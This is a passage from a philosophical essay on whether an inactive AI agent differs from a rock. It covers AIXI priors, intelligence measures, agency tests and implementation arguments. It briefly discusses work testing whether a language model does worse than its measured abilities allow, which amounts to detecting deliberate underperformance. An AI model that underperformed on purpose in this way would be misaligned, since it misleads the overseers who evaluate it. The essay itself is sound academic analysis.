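The theorem applies only while the agent expects resting to earn more than $\varepsilon$. In the box with the red and green lights, resting earns no tokens, and AIXI would eventually press. As it rests, its estimate of what resting will earn approaches the true value of zero, but resting never refutes its belief, however slight, in a game that rewards correct presses. If this game keeps a weight of one in a thousand and gives almost full reward to a player who knows the rule, AIXI will press before its estimate for resting falls much below a thousandth.

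To keep the agent still, the experimenter has to reward it for resting. A free token every five minutes would work if resting looked good enough to the agent from the start. The agent would then settle for a fifth of what it could earn.

AIXI with this prior is therefore inactive so far, but its policy differs from the rock's. The two policies also differ after any press. Suppose someone pushes the agent's arm against a button and the agent registers this as its own action. In the proof, the feared environment also shows the same observation forever after a press, so one light of the wrong colour would refute it. The agent would then act as an ordinary AIXI.

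The agent matches the rock more closely if it cares only about a fixed number of turns. Leike and Hutter show that $\varepsilon$ can then be set so small that the agent always expects more than $\varepsilon$ from resting within that lifetime. No sequence of lights and tokens makes such an agent press before its time is up, so it earns exactly what the rock earns.

This example fits a structural account well. The agent wants reward, plans perfectly and has learned all it could from the lights. One mistaken belief keeps it still, and correcting that belief would restore its full competence, whereas the rock has no belief to correct. The agent has a capacity in Block's sense, with the corrected belief as the inner condition. A defender of the black-box account can reply that an agent that gives up four fifths of its possible reward is performing badly, whatever its reasons, and that nobody would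 want to employ it as it is.

### Indifference and a failed proof

A bad prior can also stop an agent without making it afraid. Leike and Hutter describe an *indifference prior* for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ turns and two actions, press and rest. Every program on the reference machine begins with $m$ arbitrary bits, one for each turn. If a turn's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. All the bit strings are equally likely and the agent can't learn the next bit from earlier ones, so nothing it does changes the reward it expects, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

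Every policy is optimal under this prior, including the rock's. Leike and Hutter formally define AIXI as a policy that is optimal in its mixture, so on this machine a rock counts as an AIXI. The machine is unnatural, as they acknowledge, but the result shows that the formal label "AIXI" implies little about what is in the box, because a policy can be optimal under a set of beliefs even if nothing in the box has those beliefs.

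The third case, from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), concerns AIXI*tl*, a cut-down version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. Before it starts, AIXI*tl* searches all proofs up to a certain length for programs whose estimates of their own future reward are provably never too high. On each turn it follows the program with the highest estimate. Leike constructs a reference machine that first spends some steps looking for a contradiction in arithmetic, and would output an impossibly high reward if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, this never happens and the machine works like any other. But Gödel showed that a formal system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. AIXI*tl* therefore can't prove that any program's estimates are never too high, so it finds no program to follow and takes no action.

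AIXI*tl* draws up its list of programs before it receives any input, so no input can change the list. Unlike the agent with the dogmatic prior, it is inactive whatever it observes. An engineer could make it act by adding the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, but the same construction with a different machine would then make the agent with the stronger system inactive too.

### A score that depends on the machine

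The Legg-Hutter measure has its own reference machine, and an unlucky choice of that machine is just as harmful. Suppose that AIXI, on its own machine, would begin by pressing left. Suppose also that the measure gives 99% of its weight to an environment where an agent that presses left first never gets any reward, and an agent that makes any other first move gets full reward for ever. AIXI scores at most 0.01 on this measure, while the rock, whose first move is to rest, scores at least 0.99.

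One can also keep the measure fixed and give AIXI a prior that is dogmatic about a policy that throws rewards away. AIXI then scores close to the minimum. If the measure and AIXI both use the machine that is dogmatic about resting, AIXI gets the highest possible score by doing nearly what a rock does, so the rock's score can be arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter themselves give "do nothing" as an example of a policy that the right machine can make almost maximally intelligent. They conclude that the measure is subjective and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

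Alexander and Hutter are less concerned about the choice of machine. They suggest that it could reflect the existence of many kinds of intelligence, and that someone who wanted to measure chess ability could pick a machine on which chess environments have short programs. That may be useful for comparing chess players, but it doesn't help distinguish the locked agent from the rock, because changing the machine changes both scores in the same way.

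### The search for a natural machine

Perverse machines are hard to ban because it is hard to say what makes a machine perverse. One proposal requires that the machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs after a short translation. The dogmatic machine passes this test easily. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Leike and Hutter's bound implies that it needs at most four extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. In the other direction, the translation mostly has to specify the favoured policy, and "always rest" is about as short as a policy can be. The proposal also leaves open which machine should be the standard one.

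Markus Müller tried in 2010 to avoid choosing a standard machine. He considered how likely each machine is to simulate each other one, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but none exists. Averaging over all machines doesn't settle the matter either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that such averages produce the same class of priors as single machines do, so any "natural" class would have to restrict the weights given to the machines as well. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one machine, and argues that the exact choice then matters little. This is reasonable for prediction, the paper's subject, because a poor choice there causes only a bounded loss, but there is no such bound on what an agent loses by never pressing.

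Alexander and Hutter offer their symmetric machines, which treat rewards and punishments alike, as a partial answer to Leike and Hutter. These machines fix the rock's score at 0 but don't remove the agent's fear of pressing. The feared environment gives a reward of 0 after a press, and swapping rewards and punishments leaves 0 unchanged, so if the ordinary mixture is symmetric, the dogmatic one is too. On such a machine the expected reward from resting is 0 at first, so the theorem doesn't yet apply, but once resting has begun to earn rewards, the agent is as stuck as before.

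### Making the agent explore

The more successful remedies change the agent. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) draws on a proof by Laurent Orseau to explain that AIXI can stop experimenting even without a dogmatic prior. Leike describes this as the agent deciding its current strategy is good enough. The agent then misses any later change in the environment that only an experiment would reveal.

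Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe two agents that keep exploring. BayesExp works like AIXI until the amount it expects to learn from exploring exceeds a threshold, and then it explores for a while regardless of reward. The threshold falls over time. Thompson sampling picks one environment at random according to the agent's current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. With the dogmatic prior above, about one pick in eleven would come from the ordinary mixture. The agent would eventually pick an environment in which pressing is rewarded, and it would press. Receiving the first token would then permanently rule out the feared environment.

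*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between a Thompson sampling agent's performance and the best possible from its current situation shrinks to zero in every environment the agent considers possible. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) strengthens this guarantee with Inq, an agent that explores for information and approaches the best possible performance with probability 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to counter dogmatic priors. However, Thompson sampling can be slow. In fifty runs of Aslanides's maze, with no dogmatic prior, it never found the reward in the first fifty turns.

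Judging an agent only "from wherever the agent has got to" is a large concession. In a trap where every action earns nothing, all actions are equally good, so a rock at the bottom of a pit meets this standard perfectly. An agent that has to meet it in every environment must keep testing possible traps, in case one hides something valuable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that with probability 1 such an agent eventually destroys itself or loses the ability to, unless the environment offers near-maximal reward for ever. Because the agent keeps trying everything, it eventually takes any fatal action that stays within reach.

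An agent can have good reason to stop trying a risky action. In one example, a safe action always pays 0.5, and a risky one pays 0 until some unknown time, after which it pays 1. The agent initially thinks there is an even chance that this time never comes. At first, trying the risky action once is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe. If the agent tries it on turn 100 and gets nothing, its estimate of the chance that the risky action will never pay rises to 102 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent gives up for good. From outside, it may then look just like an agent that never tried the risky action. An observer would need its earlier record, or a look at its beliefs, to tell them apart.

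Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, sometimes lets the mentor choose its next actions, more often when it expects to learn more from them. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. A mentor who knew that the buttons were harmless could correct a dogmatic agent with one or two presses, but if the mentor never pressed anything, the agent could go on resting forever.

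## Definitions that ask how a system's behaviour would change

AIXI with a dogmatic prior rests because of what it expects a press to do, whereas a rock would rest whatever a press did. Several researchers have based definitions of agency or intelligence on differences of this kind. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. For example, a firm will change its prices if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but its success is an accident because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

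### The mouse and the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips to the opposite side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30%. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the left to 0.9, these figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It will also go left if it knows that the ice has become so slippery that it usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

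To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues give every variable in a causal model a partner that records the rule the variable follows. The partner of the mouse's choice is its decision rule, and the partner of the reward is the rule for placing the cheese. The experimenter changes one rule at a time, holds the others fixed and checks whether the decision rule changes. Two further checks help to interpret the result:

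- To find out what the mouse wants for its own sake, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops caring how slippery the ice is, so it only cared about its position as a means to the cheese.
- To find out whether the mouse adapts *because of* its effects, the experimenter makes its choice affect nothing. A real decision-maker should then stop adapting. A wooden door also changes how it moves when the climate gets damper, but it would do so even if nothing depended on whether it opened.

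Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under several assumptions, including that agents always do what is best for them and never switch between equally good options without a reason. AIXI with a dogmatic prior breaks the first assumption. If the experimenter stops giving it tokens for resting, it eventually presses, which looks like adaptation. But it would also start pressing if the tokens had never depended on its actions and then stopped, because it would still believe that its actions mattered, so it would fail the second check.

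The procedure reveals less about a system's inner workings than one might expect. Kenton and colleagues use "policy" to mean the rule the mouse follows in one round, which it can revise between rounds. A complete policy covers every history, including those of many rounds, so it already contains these revisions. If two systems have the same complete policy and can learn about a change only through their inputs, they will adapt in the same way, so Block's robot could pass the test with a large enough table.

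The locked agent therefore fails the test along with the rock. An experimenter can swap the buttons, double the tokens or make every press ring a bell, and neither system will change what it does. The agent that waits for its forty colours passes only if the experiment continues past them, because it looks like a rock until then and only afterwards learns which button gives tokens.

These definitions can still identify an agent that is cut off from its outputs, as long as the agent's boundary stops at the controller. The controller's signals currently have no effect, and repairing the cable would change what they do, which is the kind of change these definitions ask about. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention that Stephen Hawking had assistants who could follow his facial cues, as well as equipment that generated speech. Once a small facial movement can produce a word, a person who wants to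 talk has a reason to make it, and will presumably start to do so. If the boundary includes the broken arm, there is again nothing to observe.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as an agent depends on how the system is modelled, and the choice of boundary is one example of this. They analyse a learning program with two parts, an *actor* that picks actions and a *critic* that gives the actor estimates of how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of this program contains two agents with different goals, and a coarser one contains a single agent. They regard both models as accurate.

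### Agents that have stopped learning

Suppose an engineer trains a network until it presses the correct button for every light, then permanently switches off its learning. The network collects a token every minute until the experimenter swaps the buttons. It then keeps pressing the old ones and earns nothing, so it fails the adaptation test. A learner that adjusts to the swap passes, even if it gets a third of the lights wrong.

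Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence. They say that a trained policy will not in general count as an agent, and neither will a thermostat, which would keep turning on the heater even if the heater had begun to cool the room. In both cases they suggest considering the system together with the process that created it. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat *together with its creation process* is an agent. They consider this an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

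A network with fixed weights can still pass the test if it keeps a memory of what has happened since it was switched on and uses that memory to notice that the buttons have been swapped. Systems fail the test only if their behaviour no longer responds to evidence about what their actions do. But some of those systems are very competent, and it seems wrong to put an expert that can no longer learn in the same class as a rock. The problem is smaller if we read the definition as a test for whether a system is *now* aiming at a result, which is closer to what Kenton and colleagues want it for.

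If the definition includes the creation process, the expert counts as an agent again, but so do some rocks. Suppose a plumber picks a stone to block a pipe. If the pipe had been wider, the plumber would have picked a bigger stone, so the stone together with its creation process passes for the same reason as the thermostat. One can object that the plumber adapts, not the stone, but the same objection applies to the thermostat, whose designers do the adapting.

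Training can leave evidence in the locked agent's memory that doesn't show in its behaviour. Suppose the agent learned the rule before an engineer locked it. If the buttons had been the other way round during training, its memory would now link red with right instead of left, though it would behave the same. A tester who applied the adaptation test to the agent's memory instead of its actions would find that training shaped the memory to fit the buttons. The same test would find nothing in the rock. This goes beyond what Kenton and colleagues propose, and it requires the tester to know which part of the agent is the memory.

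### What a system could come to do

In *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013) point out that people usually judge animals, including humans, by what they could become, and propose judging machines the same way. A system's *potential* for an ability depends on how quickly, and how probably, it would attain that ability. Suppose two agents enter the box without knowing the rule, and one presses correctly after twenty lights and the other after five hundred. Their scores may be equally bad during the first ten lights, but the first agent has more potential.

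Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Development and Potential*, writes that every ability is a potential, and asks whether a universal computer could acquire any ability with the right education, if we ignore speed. Suppose such a computer is in the box with no program, and reads each light as one binary digit. It does nothing until it has received a complete program. If a program for learning the rule takes a thousand digits, a teacher who knows it can install it in under seventeen hours. Lights chosen at random would produce it with a probability of about 1 in $10^{301}$. The blank computer therefore has every potential if we ignore speed and probability, but almost none without a very good teacher if we take them into account.

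This is why Hernández-Orallo and Dowe stress that potential depends on which environments one considers and how common each is. A rock has no potential in any school, but an agent waiting for a particular patternless sequence of forty colours has high potential in a school whose first lesson is that sequence, and very little anywhere else.

The locked agent's potential depends on what counts as education. If education has to come in through the window, the agent will never gain the ability to earn tokens, and its potential is the same as the rock's. If a visit from the technician counts, the agent gains the ability within minutes. A factory could also give the rock this ability, but it would take much longer, and few environments contain such a factory. The definition can therefore separate the two by degree, according to how quickly and how probably each would gain the ability, without a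 rule about which changes leave a thing the same thing. An agent with a broken cable also has high potential if education includes repairs, because only the connection is missing.

### Environments that simulate the agent

An ordinary environment responds to what an agent has done. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, also allow environments that respond to what the agent *would* do. An *extended environment* takes the agent $\pi$ as an input along with the history:

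$$\mu(\pi,\, x_1y_1\dots x_ny_n) = x_{n+1},$$

where each $x$ is an observation with its reward and each $y$ is an action. The environment can therefore run a simulation of the agent in some other situation and base the reward on the result. Simply rewinding the environment and trying a second path wouldn't be the same, because the real agent would remember the first one.

Alexander and colleagues explain the purpose with a game whose rules depend on the contents of a box, which change from one game to the next. Players can look inside without penalty, so those who look have an advantage. In an extended environment, the player takes the place of the box, so an agent that examines itself could do better. Alexander and colleagues propose to measure this self-reflection by averaging an agent's rewards over all suitable extended environments, with the same weights as in the Legg-Hutter measure.

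In one of their environments, the agent enters a series of rooms, and a quarter of the rooms contain a button. Pushing the button earns 1 point and leaving it alone costs 1. In a room without a button, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment simulates what the agent would have done if there had been a button, and takes away a point if it would have pushed and gives a point if it wouldn't. Pushing every button brings an average of −0.5 a turn, and never pushing brings +0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps:

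| Player | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|
| Anything that never pushes, such as a rock | +0.50 |
| PPO | −0.24 |
| Q-learning | −0.45 |
| DQN | −0.47 |
| A2C | −0.50 |

The rock scores higher than all four, although it doesn't reflect on anything. It also gets full marks in two of the other environments. One rewards an agent for acting as it would have acted if all its rewards had been zero, and the other for acting as it would if its history had run backwards. A system that always does the same thing automatically meets both conditions. As with the ordinary measure, the rock's high scores in these environments have to be weighed against its low scores in the many others where a fixed response does badly.

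Extended environments can distinguish some silent agents from a rock when the Legg-Hutter measure cannot. For example, an agent that would keep pressing forever after a first press, but never makes that first press, scores the same as a rock on the Legg-Hutter measure. An extended environment can simulate what the agent would do if it had just pressed, and reward it if it would press again. Alexander and colleagues prove that two agents can receive different scores even if they behave differently only after histories that neither could reach.

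The agent that waits for forty colours also becomes much easier to find. An ordinary environment has to show it the right run. An extended one can simulate the agent on all $2^{40}$ runs before the first light and pay it if any of them would lead to a press. The program for this is short, because it doesn't have to specify the run, so this environment has far more weight than one that shows those forty colours. (An equally simple environment pays agents that would *never* press, so the waiting agent's score could turn out higher or lower than the rock's. But they need no longer be almost equal.)

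The locked agent still scores the same as a rock, because the simulation shows it doing nothing in every situation, possible or impossible. Even an environment with access to the agent's program cannot detect the idle learning machinery in it, because an extended environment counts as computable only if it gives the same output for every program that carries out the same policy. The locked agent and a one-line "do nothing" program carry out the same policy, so their scores are equal by definition. An agent with a broken cable also scores as a rock if its boundary includes the arm, but if its boundary is at the controller, it can be simulated sending its signals.

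### A program that its surroundings can rewrite

An agent that ran AIXI literally would also be silent because it would never finish computing. Orseau and Ring note in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that this happens because Legg's measure sets no limit on computing time. Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality* (1995) limits the agent's program to a short, fixed time on each turn, perhaps a hundredth of a second. If the program hasn't produced an action by then, a default action takes its place. If the default is to do nothing, an agent that thinks deeply but slowly behaves like a rock until it finishes.

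Orseau and Ring go further and put the agent's program inside the environment. They do this in two steps. First, the environment can read and rewrite the program and its memory. Then the environment also does the agent's computing, as the physical world does for a brain or a laptop. There are no longer separate channels for actions and observations, only a region of the world that initially contains the agent's program. The value of what has happened so far is

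$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the string of bits in the agent's region at time $t$, rather than a policy, and $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of earlier strings. The function $\rho$ gives the probability that the world will turn that region into $\pi_t$ next, $u$ measures how good the result is, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to time $t$. The most intelligent agent is the initial program with the highest value among those up to some maximum length.

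One example uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and it scores 1 for every moment the heart survives. If moving patterns called gliders can drift in and destroy the heart, the agent may have to learn to detect and avoid them. If no gliders ever come, something as inactive as a rock can also score perfectly, because a motionless block of four live cells never changes under the rules of the Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton.

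On this measure, the locked agent and a rock can get different scores. Suppose the working agent's program has 10,000 bits, half of them ones, and that locking it changed a single bit. The "rock" is a memory of the same size filled with zeros. At the next moment, stray radiation flips each bit with a probability of one in a million. The locked agent then has about a one in a million chance of becoming the working agent, while the blank memory would need 5,000 particular flips, a chance of 1 in $10^{30{,}000}$. If $u$ rewards the tokens that a working agent would earn, the locked agent scores higher, even though neither does anything until a bit flips. A technician who tends to repair machines would widen the gap enormously.

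The measure weights each inner change by its probability instead of allowing some changes and excluding others. This is attractive, but it makes an agent's intelligence depend on its surroundings. The locked agent scores high if the technician works next door and almost zero on a deserted moon. In a world with a machine that turns blank memories into excellent agents and leaves other programs unchanged, the blank memory would score higher than the locked agent.

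The agent's code can also matter for reasons unconnected with intelligence. Orseau and Ring point out that once the environment contains the agent's code, every agent has an environment that never rewards it and always rewards all others. Even the best learner would score lower than a rock in the environment that never rewards that learner. Another environment could give more reward to one of two programs with the same policy because its code begins with a zero.

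For an agent that is inactive so far, the forty colours are one more thing that might happen to its region, with a probability given by $\rho$. An agent cut off from its outputs is harder to describe, because no part of the world is officially its output. The cable is part of the world, and its repair has some probability too. Orseau and Ring add that the boundary between agent and environment may blur or vanish as soon as the two interact, and that an embedded agent can't compute anything without affecting its surroundings. So even a paralysed agent warms the room slightly when it thinks.

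### Is having a goal a matter of behaviour?

AI safety researchers have had a similar dispute about *goal-directedness*, roughly the extent to which a system acts to bring something about. Adam Shimi argued that it should depend only on behaviour. He saw the notion as a way to predict whether AI systems would be safe and could compete with other designs, both of which depend only on what the systems do. If two systems behaved the same way but differed in goal-directedness, that difference would not correspond to any difference in safety or competitiveness.

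A critic replied that this gets the order of causes wrong. Having a goal is one of the causes of behaviour, and a cause doesn't have to depend only on the same things as its effects. Similarly, whether a patient passes on a virus depends on how much of it they breathe out, but a patient can be infected without breathing out any, and doctors still find it useful to know who is infected. The critic also thought that human goals were the most important ones to understand, since an AI that is supposed to do what people want needs some account of wanting. A system can also be dangerous without goals if, like a nuclear weapon, it can make large and irreversible changes too fast for anyone to stop it.

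Shimi accepted most of these criticisms but kept his conclusion. He now took the opposing view to be that specifying which behaviour matters might require thinking about a system's insides. He still disagreed, though he admitted that he had no conclusive argument against that view. He later clarified that researchers could still talk about beliefs and desires and use what they know about a system's workings. Like Dennett, he wanted to attribute beliefs and desires on the basis of behaviour and circumstances. His main point was that researchers need a clearer idea of the range of behaviour that goal-directed systems show. He thought this would help even someone who wanted a structural definition, because the structure would have to produce certain behaviour.

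The restated view is hard to object to as advice about what to study first, but the locked agent is an exception to its last step. The agent has a structure that would normally lead to goal-directed behaviour, yet it shows none. A structural definition can still refer to behaviour, but only to the behaviour the structure would produce if nothing blocked it.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a behavioural measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes the measure this way: a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal predicts its choices well. A system scores lowest if it chooses at random and highest if it always takes the uniquely best action. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and always goes towards the cheese.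 Random guessing predicts each move with probability 1/2, while assuming the mouse is pursuing the cheese predicts each move with certainty, an advantage of one bit per move.

Applied to the sealed boxes, such a measure gives the rock and the locked agent no goal-directedness towards tokens, because the hypothesis that they want tokens predicts presses that never happen. The rock's score for the goal of *resting* depends on the model. If the rock is modelled as having three options on each turn and always taking "nothing", the hypothesis that it wants to rest predicts its behaviour perfectly, and it gets the maximum score, about 1.6 bits a turn. If "nothing" is modelled as its only option, it scores zero, because chance would have predicted its behaviour just as well. The measure doesn't determine which model is right. The same applies to the locked agent, and to a mouse with a broken leg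 if one draws the boundary around the leg. For the agent that waits for its forty colours, the score depends on whether the model includes any lights that would make it press.

Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a stone that craves cheese. It can't move, so its behaviour is as good as any other behaviour open to it. They grant that MacDermott and colleagues may already have dealt with this case by proving that no system is directed towards a goal it can't affect. Their other examples are harder to settle. If a mouse ends up in the same black hole whichever way it goes, one could say either that it can't affect the outcome or that it chooses between two routes of equal value. Even with an ordinary mouse, it is unclear whether the goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger. When they add a second mouse, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. They argue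 that calculating the measure then quickly becomes impractical.

Some of these problems come from confusing what a system wants with what it can do. Everitt and colleagues (2025) therefore first measure a language model's abilities in separate tests, then estimate how well it could do on a task by using them fully. If it does worse than that, it is not fully using its abilities. This is a sensible way to distinguish unwillingness from inability, but it requires the system to show its abilities somewhere. Someone who had tested the agent before locking it would find a large gap between what it could do and what it does, whereas someone who first tests it afterwards will record no abilities and conclude that it is doing as well as it can.

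Others look for goals inside the system. Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a model's internal activations. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems could pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be seeking cheese, even if nothing inside it represents cheese. To test the idea, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither the linear nor the non-linear classifiers did better than chance.

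They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, which seems too strong. The two tasks used different data, so running a network on examples of both would probably reveal which task it had learned. The weights must then contain the information, even if these classifiers couldn't extract it. The experiment does show that one can have full access to a system's parts without knowing how to read them. Someone who opens the locked agent's box with no idea how it works would be in the same position.

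Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more broadly that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any result reflects how well a chosen model fits the system. They recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with several agents. That may be good advice for systems that act, but in such a simulation the locked agent would sit still while the others acted.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, is more optimistic about looking inside a system. It proposes intervening on the system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store information about a goal and keep it stable. In an ordinary agent, a tester might change the part that seems to store the goal and see whether the agent starts to pursue something else. With the locked agent, the tester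 would have to both turn on the switch, which makes the agent press for tokens, and change the suspected goal store. If the agent then began to press for something else, such as green lights, that would be good evidence that the store had held a goal all along.

If the switch blocks only the final command to the arm, the tester could leave it alone. The part of the agent that picks a button would still be working, so the tester could change the goal store and watch whether that part picks differently. This would answer a defender of the black-box account who objects that unlocking the agent shows only what the unlocked agent wants.

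## Whether a rock has every structure

Someone who opens the locked agent's box and calls one part its memory is matching physical states with the states of a program. Several philosophers have argued that such matches are too easy to find. If any mapping from physical states to computational ones is enough for having a structure, the rock has every structure, including the locked agent's. A structural account would then be no better than a black-box account at telling the two boxes apart.

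### A rock that runs a program

Putnam made this argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He aimed it at functionalism, a theory he had helped to found, which holds that a state counts as mental because of its role in a system's organisation. His example is a *finite-state automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. It alternates between two states, A and B, so from 12:00 to 12:07 it goes through the sequence ABABABA.

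Putnam holds that a rock does this as well. Changing radiation and gravity reach it from outside, so its complete physical state is never the same twice, and anyone can pair each moment of its history with a step of the machine's. To keep things simple, suppose the rock is lying in the sun and warms by a tenth of a degree a minute:

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
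|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's temperature (°C) | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 20.6 |
| First machine | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Second machine | A | B | B | B | B | B | B |

For the first machine, "A" means a temperature between 20.0 and 20.1, or 20.2 and 20.3, and so on, while "B" covers the gaps. This grouping is odd, but it puts the rock in A whenever the machine is in A. The second machine moves from A to B and stays there. The rock runs that machine too if A covers only the first minute and B covers the rest.

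Searle (1990) similarly argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the molecules in the wall behind him move in so many ways that some pattern among them matches the structure of Wordstar, a word processor of the time. He added that a big enough wall is running every program, including any that a brain runs.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that someone who knew the right map could in principle connect a monitor to a rock and display the program's output. But nobody could draw up that map without first working out what the program does at each step. That work seems to happen while someone prepares the map, as it does with the list in Block's look-up machine.

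### What the rock would have done

Chalmers (1996) replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that Putnam had matched the rock to only one run of the machine. To implement the machine, the rock would have to follow the machine's rule from any state, however it got there, and it fails this condition in two ways.

First, the rock's transitions are unreliable. If a cloud had kept the rock at 20.35 degrees for an extra minute, it would have stayed in B when the machine has to move to A. Second, the map leaves out states that never came up. Suppose the machine also has states C and D, which lead to each other, but it enters them only if someone starts it in one of them. No temperature in the table corresponds to C or D, so nothing about the rock makes it true that C would lead to D.

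Putnam had dismissed a related objection because it relied on vague comparisons between possible worlds. Chalmers's condition doesn't need such comparisons because it requires only a regularity, like the law of gravity, that holds whenever the system is in the relevant state.

He then shows that the rock can meet the condition if it has a *clock*, a part that goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. A wristwatch strapped to the rock could serve as the clock, and a scratch on the rock's surface could serve as the dial. With the dial at 1, successive ticks stand for A, B, A, B, and with the dial at 2 they stand for C, D, C, D. Every conditional then holds, provided the clock keeps entering new states.

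Putnam's result therefore still holds almost unchanged for machines that receive no input. Chalmers concludes that such machines are the wrong things to compare with minds, because each of their runs follows a fixed sequence of states. A wind-up toy could go through every state of a person's life in order, but it would have gone through the same states if the world had gone differently.

### A rock that keeps a record

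The box has a window, so its contents do receive input. Putnam accepted that a rock doesn't implement every automaton with inputs and outputs, since the outputs at least have to be right. But he claimed that anything with the right outputs for its inputs implements the automaton, whatever is inside it. If so, he said, functionalism implies behaviourism. In the terms used here, the structural account would be no different from the black-box account.

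Chalmers again finds the argument faulty but repairable, this time by adding an *input memory*, which ends up in a different state after every different series of inputs. His example is two machines that output zero whatever they receive. One does nothing else, and the other first works out whether each input is a prime number. If the first machine is given an input memory and a dial, it implements the second.

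The same trick works on the locked agent. We can wrap the rock in film that gains a stripe of the same colour each time a red or green light shines on it. The agent's memory is in a definite state after red, green, red, so we can map the film with those three stripes to that state, and do the same for every other series of lights. Under this map, the rock passes through the agent's states correctly whatever lights the experimenter shines at it, and both output nothing. The map has over a million entries for the twentieth light alone, but no condition so far forbids that.

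One could object that the agent's switch is also part of its state. With the switch on, the agent would press buttons, and no striped rock does that. This is a good objection to the rock, but not to a look-up table with arms and its own switch.

### States with parts

Chalmers's solution is to describe a system's state as a list of parts, each in its own region of space, with a rule for how each part changes. The rule must hold for every combination of parts, including those that no series of inputs would produce.

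Suppose the agent has two memory cells. The first stores the colour of the latest light, and the second stores whether that light matched the one before. We imitate the cells by giving the rock two strips of film, one for each cell, and both strips record every light. The map reads the last stripe on the first strip and compares the last two stripes on the second. This gives the correct contents of both cells for any series of lights.

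Now suppose the latest light was green, and an experimenter changes the agent's first cell to red. The equivalent change to the rock is to swap its first strip for one that ends in red. When the next light is red, the agent compares it with the first cell and writes "same" in the second. But the rock's second strip ends in green and then red, which, under the map, means "different". The strips never affected each other, and the imitation worked only because both strips had been exposed to the same lights.

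A system could still imitate the agent blindly if each strip copied the contents of both strips at every light, but the strips would then double in length each time. With three parts they would triple, and Chalmers calculates that after a hundred steps each would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times its original length. A brain has far more than three parts, so a system imitating one this way would outgrow the known universe in a fraction of a second.

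This solves the problem for every object that anyone will ever find in a box. Chalmers concedes that the solution is incomplete, because the exploding imitator is still logically possible and he thinks it shouldn't count. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open. He also worries that his condition about separate regions is too strict, since ordinary computers move data around their memory and one variable may be in different places at different times. But dropping the condition would allow the false cases again.

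Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that theories like this one still leave a weaker version of the problem, because the laws of nature allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts this and says that if two of those automata were each sufficient for a mind, there would be two minds.

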